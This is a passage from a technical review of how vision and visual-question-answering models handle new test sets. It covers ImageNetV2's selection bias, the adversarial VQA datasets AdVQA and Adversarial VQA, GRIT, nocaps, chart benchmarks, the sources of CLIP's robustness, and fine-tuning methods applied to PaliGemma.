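| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points across three sets of correctly labelled photographs from one website. The researchers conclude that models generalize poorly from easy images to slightly harder ones. But this conclusion doesn't explain the result for the matched set. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched images should have been, if anything, slightly easier than the originals.

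### How noisy selection made ImageNetV2 harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had made the new images harder. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people in general would select an image, and choosing images by that estimate introduces a bias.

They illustrate it with coins. One pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and another contains ordinary coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the ordinary coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The kept coins match the trick coins on those ten flips but will land heads only half the time in later flips.

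ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the unclear photographs from their set, whereas the new Flickr candidates were unfiltered. When nine of ten workers selected a candidate, it was therefore more likely to be a lucky result for a mediocre image than it would have been for an original ImageNet photograph. Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simplified model. The true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original set and a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates. These are two curves between 0 and 1, and the first leans further toward 1. If *n* workers judge each image, matching produces a mixture of the two:

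- a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) distributed like the original images, and
- a share (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) distributed like the unfiltered candidates.

If α and β are both 2 and ten workers judge each image, 29% of the "matched" set is no clearer than the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, that share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear despite the matching. They found the same bias in the earlier study's data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

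The last step was to estimate how much accuracy would have dropped if the new images had been as clear as the old ones. The average drop for the models they tested was 11.7 points. Reweighting the new images by the 40 workers' judgments reduced it to 5.7. Judgments from 40 workers still contain some noise, and two ways of correcting for it gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points. Their main result is the lower figure, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points. By that estimate, about 70% of the original drop came from images that were harder for people to recognize.

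The other 3.6 points may also be partly due to the new images being harder. Engstrom and colleagues mention that some workers select more images than others regardless of category, and their correction doesn't account for this. The original images had also passed two rounds of human judgment, several years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. The rest of the drop could come from the new images being unfamiliar to the models or from years of tuning on the original test images.

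Models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set, but in a small experiment people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new images are harder only for the models, so drops on new test sets may not all come from images that are also harder for people.

Nobody appears to have repeated the collection of a VQA dataset in this way. *GRIT* (Gupta, Marten and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, with a benchmark that uses a part of VQAv2 that its creators collected at the time but never released. Nobody could have tuned a model on those questions. But they come from the original round of collection, so results on them can't show what would happen if someone gave the same instructions to new workers. Anyone who tries this should expect the same bias, because a natural way to match new questions to old ones is by how many of the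 ten annotators agree on the answer, and that is also a noisy estimate.

### AdVQA

A larger change is to keep the image source and collect the questions in a new way. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, asked crowd workers to write questions that a particular model would get wrong. The model was MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 VQA Challenge. The resulting dataset, AdVQA, uses COCO photographs that weren't in the model's training data. The procedure had three steps:

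1. A worker saw a photograph, typed a question and got the model's answer. The worker continued until the model gave a wrong answer or had answered ten questions, and could skip the photograph after three failed attempts.
2. Two other workers checked that the answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the image and only from the image. A third settled disagreements.
3. Ten more people answered each remaining question, as in VQAv2.

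For a photograph of a cat wearing a tie, a VQAv2 question is "Does the cat look happy?", while the AdVQA question is how many cartoon drawings are on the tie. AdVQA has 28,522 questions, 23,399 of them in the test set.

| | VQAv2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers questioned | 73.6 | 10.3 |
| MoViE+MCAN, another training run | 71.4 | 26.6 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.6 | 26.9 |
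| VisualBERT | 70.4 | 28.7 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| BERT, which receives only the question | 39.5 | 26.9 |

People agree on answers more often in AdVQA than in VQAv2, perhaps because AdVQA's questions are more specific, so vague questions don't explain the models' low scores. Most models given the image do no better than BERT, which gets only the question, or than a program that always gives the most common answer of the right type, which scores 27.4%.

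### Why selecting a model's errors exaggerates the gap

The test set is designed so that the copy of MoViE+MCAN that workers questioned scores close to zero. It gets 10.3% overall, mainly through partial credit, and about 0.1% on questions where all ten annotators agreed. A second copy, trained in the same way from a different random start, scores 16 points higher overall. The difference reflects mistakes specific to one training run.

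The second copy's score is also too low to be a fair measure of its ability, because two copies of a model make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that each copy answers 700 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, that both are right on 625 and that both are wrong on 225. If the test set keeps only the 300 questions that the first copy got wrong, the first copy scores 0%. The second gets 75 of them right, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 25% even though no new questions were written. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to any other model trained on VQAv2.

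The yes/no questions show signs of this. Always answering "no" gets 62.3% of them right, and BERT gets 67.6% without the image, but VisualBERT gets only 55.5% with it. A model given the image should do at least as well as one without it. But if VQAv2-trained models answer "yes" too often, the questions they get wrong will mostly have the answer "no", and any model with the same tendency will score below chance on them.

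Counting the questions that the model answered correctly gives a better measure of how hard the workers' questions were. Workers trying to confuse the model asked 75,669 questions in total. They reported wrong answers to 43.7% of these, and checkers confirmed wrong answers to 37.7% of the total. The model therefore gave no clearly wrong answer to between about 56% and 62% of the questions, compared with a score of 73.6% on VQAv2. The gap is roughly 11 to 17 points, rather than the 63 points in the table. The comparison is loose because people judged one set of answers and a program scored the other, and because some of the workers' questions were invalid.

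Some of the remaining gap comes from harder kinds of questions. In AdVQA's validation set, 32% of the questions have a number as the answer, compared with 11% in VQAv2, and 18% are yes/no questions, compared with 38%. About 15% can be answered by copying text from the image, which probably explains why M4C scores higher on AdVQA than models that beat it on VQAv2. Answers missing from a standard VQAv2 answer list matter less, since the list covers 77% of the questions.

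Training on similar questions helped a little. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models further on AdVQA's validation set, and their test scores rose from 28.7% to 33.1% and from 27.4% to 32.9%. The validation set has only 5,123 questions, so these scores underestimate what models trained on a full-sized set of AdVQA questions would reach.

### Adversarial VQA

*Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset with a similar name and method, but it changes the images as well as the questions. The first two rounds of collection used web photographs from Conceptual Captions. The third added pictures posted on Reddit and frames from films.

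To avoid depending on one model's mistakes, Li and colleagues used a model picked at random from LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER to answer each question. Workers had up to five attempts per image to write a question the model got wrong, and nine other people then answered each successful question. After each round, the researchers added the new questions to the training data and retrained the models for the next round. Workers needed 1.6 attempts on average, and they didn't need more in later rounds.

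The table shows scores on the test set before and after the models trained on the new questions. In both cases, the training data included VQAv2 and Visual Genome's questions.

| Model | VQAv2 | Adversarial VQA | Adversarial VQA, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 67.6 | 19.7 | 22.8 |
| LXMERT | 72.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 |
| UNITER-Base | 72.7 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.8 | 20.6 | 24.8 |

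UpDown was not used in the collection, but it scores about as low as the models that were. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the workers found weaknesses common to many models. The low score is equally consistent with the selection effect, because UpDown was trained on the same data as those models and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

Li and colleagues measured human accuracy by scoring one annotator's answers against those of the other nine. People reached 78.2%, close to the 80.8% reported for VQAv2, so the two tests are about equally hard for people. A model choosing only from the usual VQAv2 answer list could score up to 79.3% on the new test, so answers missing from the list can explain only a small part of the models' failure.

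Unfamiliarity with the new questions also explains little of the drop, as far as training can show. UNITER-Base scores 53.9 points lower on Adversarial VQA than on VQAv2, and training on about 142,000 of the new questions recovers only 5.3 of those points. When Li and colleagues trained UNITER-Base on the new questions alone, it got about 25% of the new test questions right but scored 60.0% on VQAv2, a dataset it had never trained on. This suggests that Adversarial VQA is a much harder test. For models of this period, both adversarial datasets are mainly hard tests, although their creators present them as tests of robustness.

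Li and colleagues sorted 900 of these difficult questions by hand and found that 30% required counting, 21% involved a relation between objects, 21% required common sense and 15% required reading text. The share of workers' questions that required counting rose from 23% in the first round to 35% in the third, and the objects to count became smaller and more often partly hidden.

The effect of the new images is harder to judge. Before training on any adversarial questions, UNITER-Base scored 23.3% on questions about film frames, 19.6% on those about Reddit pictures and 20.6% on first-round questions about web photographs. Since the dataset keeps only questions that a model failed, we would expect similar scores whatever the images are like. A more informative measure is the share of questions that fooled the model during collection, which fell from 49% in the second round to 34% in the third,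 when film frames and Reddit pictures were added. The new sources evidently didn't make the models easier to fool. Li and colleagues suspect that film frames are easier because they mostly show people, as many COCO photographs do.

### Later results on AdVQA

A fixed set of questions that fooled a model from 2020 becomes easier as models improve, and also as they become less like that model. *FRAMES-VQA* reports scores for PaliGemma, which has three billion parameters:

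| PaliGemma | VQAv2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.4 | 30.5 |
| After fine-tuning on VQAv2 | 86.3 | 49.8 |

The fine-tuned PaliGemma scores 23 points higher on AdVQA than UNITER-Large did, and its gap between VQAv2 and AdVQA is 36.5 points, compared with 46.6 for UNITER-Large. Ordinary VQAv2 training accounts for 19 points of PaliGemma's AdVQA score, so the two tests have a lot in common. *FRAMES-VQA* classes AdVQA as near OOD and OK-VQA as one of three far datasets, yet PaliGemma scores almost as high on OK-VQA (48.3%) as on AdVQA. That is slightly better than OK-VQA's similarity to VQAv2 would suggest.

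It is unclear how much of the improvement since 2021 comes from better counting and reading. PaliGemma has a different design and much more pretraining than MoViE+MCAN, so it probably shares fewer of that model's mistakes, which alone would raise its score. To find out, researchers could have workers question PaliGemma and compare how many attempts they need to make each model fail. Sheng and colleagues had planned to replace MoViE+MCAN with newer models in this way.

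### New image sources in GRIT

GRIT tests the same skill on photographs from different collections. It covers seven tasks, two of which combine images with language. In VQA, the model answers a question about an image. In the referring expression task, the model gets a phrase such as "man on end black suit" and draws a box around the object it describes. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

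| Task | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | VQAv2 | DAQUAR, with questions about indoor scenes; DCE-VQA, with questions about a wide range of objects |
| Referring expressions | RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, on COCO photographs | RefCLEF, on photographs from another collection |

Gupta and colleagues offer a restricted version of the benchmark in which developers may train only on listed datasets, so "new source" means the same thing for every model. They report a new-source score and an aggregate, which is the average of the same-source and new-source scores. For GPV-1, a general-purpose model from the same research group, the VQA aggregate is 50.6% and the new-source score is 38.0%, which gives a same-source score of 2 × 50.6 − 38.0 = 63.2%.

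| Model | Task | Same source | New source | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPV-1 | VQA | 63.2 | 38.0 | 25.2 |
| GPV-2 | VQA | 73.7 | 53.3 | 20.4 |
| GPV-1 | Referring expressions | 33.2 | 18.4 | 14.8 |
| GPV-2 | Referring expressions | 63.6 | 39.4 | 24.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | Locating body joints | 69.5 | 72.1 | −2.6 |

These drops are measured from the source score, and GRIT has no scores from models trained on the new sources, so it can't show whether the new questions are unfamiliar or harder. About 70% of the new-source VQA questions come from DCE-VQA, which draws on Visual Genome. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, LXMERT's drop from VQAv2 to Visual Genome came mostly from the difference in difficulty, which could also explain much of GPV-1's 25-point drop.

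The images may not be very new either, since Visual Genome and COCO share many photographs. DCE-VQA changes the objects more deliberately. In *Webly Supervised Concept Expansion for General Purpose Vision Models*, Kamath, Clark and colleagues (2022) built the larger DCE benchmark around 492 kinds of object, compared with the 80 labeled in COCO, and included as many uncommon ones as they could.

The other rows also have complications. GPV-1 wasn't trained on referring expressions, so both scores behind its 14.8-point drop are on a task that was new to it. GPV-2 isn't eligible for the restricted version because its object detector was trained on Open Images and Objects365, which aren't on the list of permitted training data. The detector was also trained on Visual Genome, which the rules allow, so some of the VQA photographs meant to be new may have been in its training data. GPV-2 still lost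 20 points on VQA, which suggests that the questions and answers contributed to the drop.

A new test set can also be easier than the old one, which hides any loss from unfamiliarity. Mask R-CNN did better on the new source, photographs of construction workers, because those mostly show one person in full view. Gupta and colleagues report something similar for VQA questions that mention objects or other concepts missing from the training data. GPV-1 answered 74.0% of them correctly, compared with 58.3% of the other questions. Many of the questions with new concepts were yes/no questions, and others used a new phrase such as "winter glove" for something familiar.

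GRIT also includes 385 VQA questions with both a clean and a distorted copy of each image. Distortions such as blur and noise lowered GPV-1's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.1% and GPV-2's from 72.4% to 61.8%. As with restyled images, some of this loss probably comes from missing detail.

### Unfamiliar objects in captions

The captioning test *nocaps* (2019) separates difficulty from unfamiliarity more clearly. Harsh Agrawal, Karan Desai and colleagues collected captions for 15,100 photographs from Open Images, many of which show objects that COCO's captions rarely or never mention. The standard training data is COCO's captions, plus Open Images photographs that have object labels but no captions. Kamath and colleagues use the *nocaps* photographs for the captioning part of DCE.

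The dataset sorts its images by whether they show only objects that COCO labels, only other objects, or both. Scores use CIDEr, which rewards a caption for sharing phrases with those that people wrote and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. It isn't a percentage and can exceed 100. These are scores on the validation images:

| | Only COCO objects | Both | Only new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
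| UpDown, trained on COCO captions | 78.1 | 57.7 | 31.3 |
| UpDown, with detected object names added | 80.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| People | 84.4 | 85.0 | 95.7 |

People scored highest on the images with only new objects, so those images aren't harder to describe, but UpDown lost 60% of its score on them. In the second row, an object detector trained on Open Images named what was in the picture, and the captioning program had to use those names. This recovered about three quarters of the loss. UpDown lost score largely because it had never learned to use the words, much like a VQA classifier whose answer list lacks the right answer.

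Captioning models passed the human CIDEr score on nocaps by 2021. They had trained on far more images and text than the benchmark originally allowed, so fewer of its objects were new to them.

### Charts

VQA about charts has its own benchmarks. An early one, ChartQA, took its charts from four websites, including Statista and the Pew Research Center. By 2024, some open models appeared to do better than leading commercial ones on these benchmarks. *CharXiv* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested this by slightly changing the charts or questions in older benchmarks, and accuracy fell by up to 34.5%. The altered versions may have been somewhat harder, but the changes were so small that the models had probably learned the style of particular charts and questions.

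CharXiv is a new test with 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Some questions ask for basic information, such as the label on an axis, and others require reasoning about the data. In the original paper, GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the basic questions and 47.1% on the reasoning questions, while people scored 92.1% and 80.5%. GPT-4o could evidently read most of the charts, so its low reasoning score had more to do with the difficulty of the questions than with the charts being unfamiliar. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on the reasoning questions, about the same as people, although the benchmark was public and may have been in the training data by then.

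*ChartQAPro* (2025), by Masry, Islam and colleagues, has 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts from 157 sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA and 55.8% on ChartQAPro. The new set has more varied charts, including infographics and dashboards, which may be unfamiliar to the model. It also has questions that are harder for other reasons, such as hypothetical questions, questions that depend on an earlier conversation and questions with no answer. The 35-point drop combines the effects of all these differences, and ChartQAPro is too small to train a reference model that could separate them.

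## Comparing training methods

Comparing training methods on the same test set avoids the main problem with newly collected test sets, because the test's difficulty can't explain a difference in scores. The comparisons below vary the pretraining data, how the model gives its answer, the limits on fine-tuning, or the signal the model learns from.

### Pretraining on captioned images

Agrawal and colleagues repeated their transfer experiments on ViLBERT and ALBEF without pretraining the models on captioned images. The models still started from the weights of the language model BERT, but they learned how words relate to pictures from a single VQA dataset.

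Pretraining on captions helped in almost every combination of training and test dataset, though usually not by much. With 4 million images, the median gain was 1.9 points for the ALBEF classifier and 4.9 for the generative version. Extending the pretraining to 14 million images added a median of only 0.1 points for the classifier and 0.6 for the generative version.

Each model's largest gain from pretraining was on an unfamiliar dataset (GQA for ViLBERT fine-tuned on VizWiz, and VQAv2 for ALBEF fine-tuned on GQA). But pretraining also raised in-distribution scores, so it did not reliably narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The ALBEF classifier gained 6.3 points on VQAv2 but only 5.1 on VQA-CP, which widened its gap.

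The exceptions mostly involve VizWiz. Pretraining helped least when VizWiz was the test set, perhaps because captioned images from the web include few blurred or badly framed photographs. Pretraining also lowered accuracy for some models fine-tuned on VizWiz. Agrawal and colleagues leave the reason for later work.

Including the test photographs in pretraining seems to have little effect, at least for ViLBERT. ALBEF's pretraining data, unlike ViLBERT's, includes COCO and Visual Genome, which could partly explain ALBEF's gains. But when Agrawal and colleagues pretrained ViLBERT on the same 4 million images as ALBEF, they found no significant difference in the results.

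### Generating answers instead of choosing them

Agrawal and colleagues found that generative models usually lost less accuracy on unfamiliar datasets than classifiers did. The difference was clearest with ALBEF. The generative models may have lost less because of their larger vocabulary, but they might also have learned the task in a way that transfers better.

The retest on shared answers helps to separate these explanations, because the right answer was always one the classifier could choose. Over the twelve transfers, the average drop from the target-trained reference is 23.7 points for the ALBEF classifier and 23.2 for generative ALBEF. For ViLBERT, the drops are 25.6 points for the classifier and 26.0 for the generative version. The advantage of generating answers almost disappears on these questions, so most of it probably comes from the larger vocabulary.

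Exact matching understates the benefit of generative training. The ViLBERT classifier usually outscored generative ViLBERT under automatic scoring, but the generative version did better on all four test datasets when people judged the answers.

Pretraining also affects the comparison. Without it, generative ALBEF's accuracy fell 0.9 points more than the classifier's between VQAv2 and VQA-CP. With pretraining on 14 million images, it fell 2.6 points less. The generative version has a six-layer answer-writing network that starts from pretrained weights, while the classifier has a small network trained from scratch. Some of the difference may come from how many pretrained weights each version reuses.

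### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Training on captioned web images might make a model more robust because it learns from the captions, or just because the images are varied. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog". Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses only about 6.

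Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of this difference. They measured effective robustness, which is accuracy above what is normal for a model with the same ImageNet score. Training on more data of the same kind doesn't change effective robustness, so dataset size alone was unlikely to be the cause.

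To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one CLIP model on the photographs and this text, and trained the same image network on the photographs and their category labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy on the other test sets, far below the trend for OpenAI's CLIP. However, the models were weak. The best captions gave 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and about 3% on sketches, which left little room for a difference in robustness to show.

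The reverse experiment is more convincing. Fang and colleagues removed nearly all the language from a set of 15 million varied Flickr photographs. They pretrained an image network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions. Its effective robustness was also similar. Neither changing the text prompts nor using CLIP's style of training objective on ImageNet made any real difference. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them.

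Varied training data could include near copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such copies in LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. One test set, ImageNet-Sketch, has black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories. LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%.

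Researchers removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test drawing than any ImageNet training image was, a total of 8.3 million out of 201 million images. CLIP scored 50.2% on the drawings when trained on the full set and 44.8% when trained on the reduced set. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would score about 14% on the drawings, so the close matches explained only about 5 of CLIP's 36 extra points.

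But a test drawing of a dog can be easier for a model that has trained on drawings of cats, and those drawings remained in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole category. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. By their estimate, at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removal were renditions. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images:

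| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't solve the problem. The model trained only on photographs still had CLIP's usual effective robustness on unfamiliar kinds of photograph, such as those of objects seen from odd angles.

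Training on photographs did help a little with renditions. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. These results are for image classification, but they also matter for interpreting a VQA test, because its photographs can be absent from the pretraining data and still be similar in kind to photographs that are in it.

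### Fine-tuning PaliGemma on VQAv2

*FRAMES-VQA* compares ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model, PaliGemma. Ordinary fine-tuning here uses LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix *W*₀ becomes *W*₀ + *BA*, where *B* has only eight columns and *A* only eight rows. Training on VQAv2 raised accuracy on all ten datasets:

| Test | Group | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
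|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | In-distribution | 54.4 | 86.3 | 31.9 |
| IV-VQA | Near | 64.0 | 94.4 | 30.5 |
| CV-VQA | Near | 44.7 | 69.4 | 24.6 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Near | 50.1 | 78.9 | 28.8 |
| VQA-CP | Near | 54.3 | 86.2 | 31.9 |
| VQA-CE | Near | 30.7 | 71.7 | 41.1 |
| AdVQA | Near | 30.5 | 49.8 | 19.4 |
| TextVQA | Far | 14.9 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| VizWiz | Far | 16.8 | 22.9 | 6.1 |
| OK-VQA | Far | 28.6 | 48.3 | 19.7 |

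Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 45.7% to 75.1% on the near datasets and from 20.1% to 37.8% on the far ones. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose more, so the gap between VQAv2 and the far average grew from 34 to 49 points. The model became more accurate on every test, so the wider gap does not mean that fine-tuning made it worse.

The near average combines very different scores. The score on IV-VQA, 94.4%, is higher than the score on VQAv2, probably because IV-VQA keeps only questions on which all annotators agreed. The VQA-CP score is also high, but many of its questions were in the training data. Without these two datasets, the near average falls to 67.5%. The AdVQA score, 49.8%, is closer to the scores on the far datasets than to those on the other near datasets.

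In image classification, fine-tuning often lowers accuracy on unfamiliar data. *FRAMES-VQA* suggests that VQA is different because PaliGemma keeps its structure and training objective during fine-tuning, whereas an image classifier usually gets a new output layer and objective.

Another reason may be that the models had not yet learned to answer in the expected form. LLaVA-7B scored 3.3% on VQAv2 before fine-tuning and 72.5% after. The first score is far too low for a model that can hold conversations about images, so LLaVA was probably answering in full sentences, which exact matching rejects. PaliGemma started with a higher score, so answer format can explain less of its improvement, but some of it may also come from learning to give short answers.

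### Keeping the weights close to where they started

Fine-tuning can overwrite useful things a model learned in pretraining. To prevent this, several methods limit how far the weights move. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and θₜ the weights after some fine-tuning.

WiSE-FT averages the two after training:

θ̃ = αθₜ + (1 − α)θ₀.

Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the pretrained one. *FRAMES-VQA* uses α = 0.5, which is like applying half of the LoRA correction.

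Other methods act during training. L2-SP adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θₜ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, so each further step away from the start costs more. A projection method instead sets a maximum distance γ. If the weights go beyond it, the method moves them straight back to the limit:

θ̃ = θ₀ + (θₜ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θₜ − θ₀‖/γ).

If a layer's weights have moved a distance of 5 and the limit is 2, the method divides the movement by 2.5. If they have moved a distance of 1, it changes nothing. TPGM learns a limit for each layer from validation data. FTP is a faster version that learns the limits from the previous step's training data.

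SPD restricts only some layers. If *g* is the latest gradient, SPD calculates

*c* = −*g*ᵀ(θₜ − θ₀)

for each layer. Suppose one weight has risen by 0.4 since pretraining. If *g* = −0.5, the next step will raise it further, *c* is 0.2 and SPD leaves it free. If *g* = 0.5, training now pushes the weight back toward its starting value, *c* is −0.2 and SPD pulls it in.

*FRAMES-VQA* also tests linear probing, which trains only the output layer, and LP-FT, which starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes the rest. These are the results for PaliGemma trained on VQAv2:

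| Method | VQAv2 | Near average | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 |
| Linear probing | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 |

WiSE-FT scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on all ten datasets. It averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and was designed for cases where the pretrained model is better on unfamiliar data and the fine-tuned model is better on familiar data. Here the pretrained model was worse on everything, so there was no lost ability for averaging to restore. This result is for α = 0.5, which weights the two models equally. A value near 1 would have lowered accuracy much less, but the model would have been almost the same as one produced by ordinary fine-tuning.

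The FTP results are more useful for finding causes. FTP scored 4.5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2 but 4.2 points higher on average across the far test sets. The largest gain was on TextVQA, where FTP scored 49.1% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 42.1%. The gains on VizWiz and OK-VQA were 2.8 points each. TextVQA requires reading text in images, which VQAv2 seldom does, so ordinary fine-tuning may have weakened a reading skill that PaliGemma gained in pretraining. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early might also preserve that skill, so a fair test would compare the two methods at the same VQAv2 accuracy.

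SPD improved all three scores, but only by about one point each. On a test as large as VQAv2, a gain of that size is unlikely to be sampling error, though it could still reflect variation between training runs. On the much smaller VizWiz set, SPD's advantage was 0.1 points.

*FRAMES-VQA* repeated the comparison in three other settings, with a tenth of the training data. The table shows the change from ordinary fine-tuning, in points. "Far" is the average on TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA.

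| Model and training data | FTP, in-distribution | FTP, far | SPD, in-distribution | SPD, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma with LoRA, VQAv2 | −4.5 | +4.2 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| PaliGemma, all weights trained, VQAv2 | −0.4 | +6.0 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| LLaVA-7B with LoRA, VQAv2 | −4.5 | −2.5 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| PaliGemma with LoRA, GQA | −2.0 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +1.1 |

*FRAMES-VQA* interprets these results as agreeing with the main experiment. The SPD results do, but FTP's average scores on LLaVA were all worse than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The constraints helped most when all of PaliGemma's weights could change, which makes sense because LoRA already limits what fine-tuning can change.

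However, training all the weights gives scores of about 95% on VQAv2, which is close to the highest score that disagreement among the annotators allows and 9 points higher than LoRA reached with ten times the data. Some of the validation questions may have been in the training data, which would make these scores too high. The scores on the far test sets don't depend on those questions, so they are a safer basis for comparing the methods.

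The GQA experiment also provides a newer example of transfer between datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of GQA, PaliGemma scored 65.0% on VQAv2, 21.3 points below the copy trained on VQAv2. ALBEF dropped by a similar amount, 21.8 points, on the same transfer, although it was less accurate than PaliGemma on both datasets. Training PaliGemma on all of GQA might have changed the size of its drop.

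Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on unfamiliar data, as it did when *FRAMES-VQA* trained only the output layer on GQA. Average accuracy fell from 45.7% to 39.6% on test sets close to the training data and from 20.1% to 14.4% on those further from it.

*FRAMES-VQA* looked for signs of robustness in the models' attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. For each question token, it divided the attention to the question by the attention to the image. FTP had the highest ratio (2.72, compared with 1.89 for ordinary fine-tuning), and *FRAMES-VQA* suggests that attention within the question may help robustness. The other methods don't fit this pattern well. LP-FT did badly on far datasets with a ratio of 2.39, while SPD did better with a ratio of 1.93.

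### Aligning features without target answers

Someone who wants to use a VQA model on a new kind of image often has plenty of images and questions but no answers. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to use this unlabelled data. It trains the model to answer questions from the source dataset while making its internal features similar for the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues write the training loss as

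*L* = *L*_answers(source) + λ*L*_difference(source, target),

where λ sets how much the similarity matters.

They tested two measures of the difference. Moment matching compares simple statistics of the features, such as their averages. DANN trains a small classifier to tell which dataset an example came from, then reverses the training signal from the classifier to the VQA model, so the model learns features that make the datasets harder to tell apart.

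Training for both goals at once was unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a two-stage version of DANN. They first trained an image feature extractor to produce similar features for both datasets while keeping the original features' content, then trained the VQA model on its output. These are the scores for MAC when only the test images have a new style:

| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | Moment matching | Two-stage DANN | Trained on restyled images |
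|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 49.1 |
| GQA | 37.3 | 37.4 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 42.1 |
| CLEVR | 45.9 | 45.7 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 90.0 |

On GQA, two-stage DANN recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy that training on restyled images could recover. The share was slightly smaller on VQAv2 and only 2% on CLEVR. The scores for one-stage DANN are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues repeated the training and kept only the runs that didn't collapse.

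In a separate experiment on CLEVR, two-stage DANN raised MAC's accuracy from 62.6% to 65.2%, while fine-tuning on a tenth of the labelled restyled data raised it to 82.1%. DANN's largest gain was 8.9 points, for NSCL, a model that identifies objects first and reasons about them in a separate step. DANN made LXMERT less accurate.

On pairs of real datasets, Zhang and colleagues report only marginal gains. One reason may be that real datasets also differ in their answers. If half the questions in one dataset are yes/no and the other dataset has none, making their features look alike will match some yes/no questions with questions about colors or objects. The method can then remove information the model needs. Chao and colleagues had more success in multiple-choice VQA, but Zhang and colleagues note that most of their improvement came from aligning the answer options. Aligning the questions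 added less than 0.4 points.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce the answers in its training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, using tasks whose rules or images they could change.

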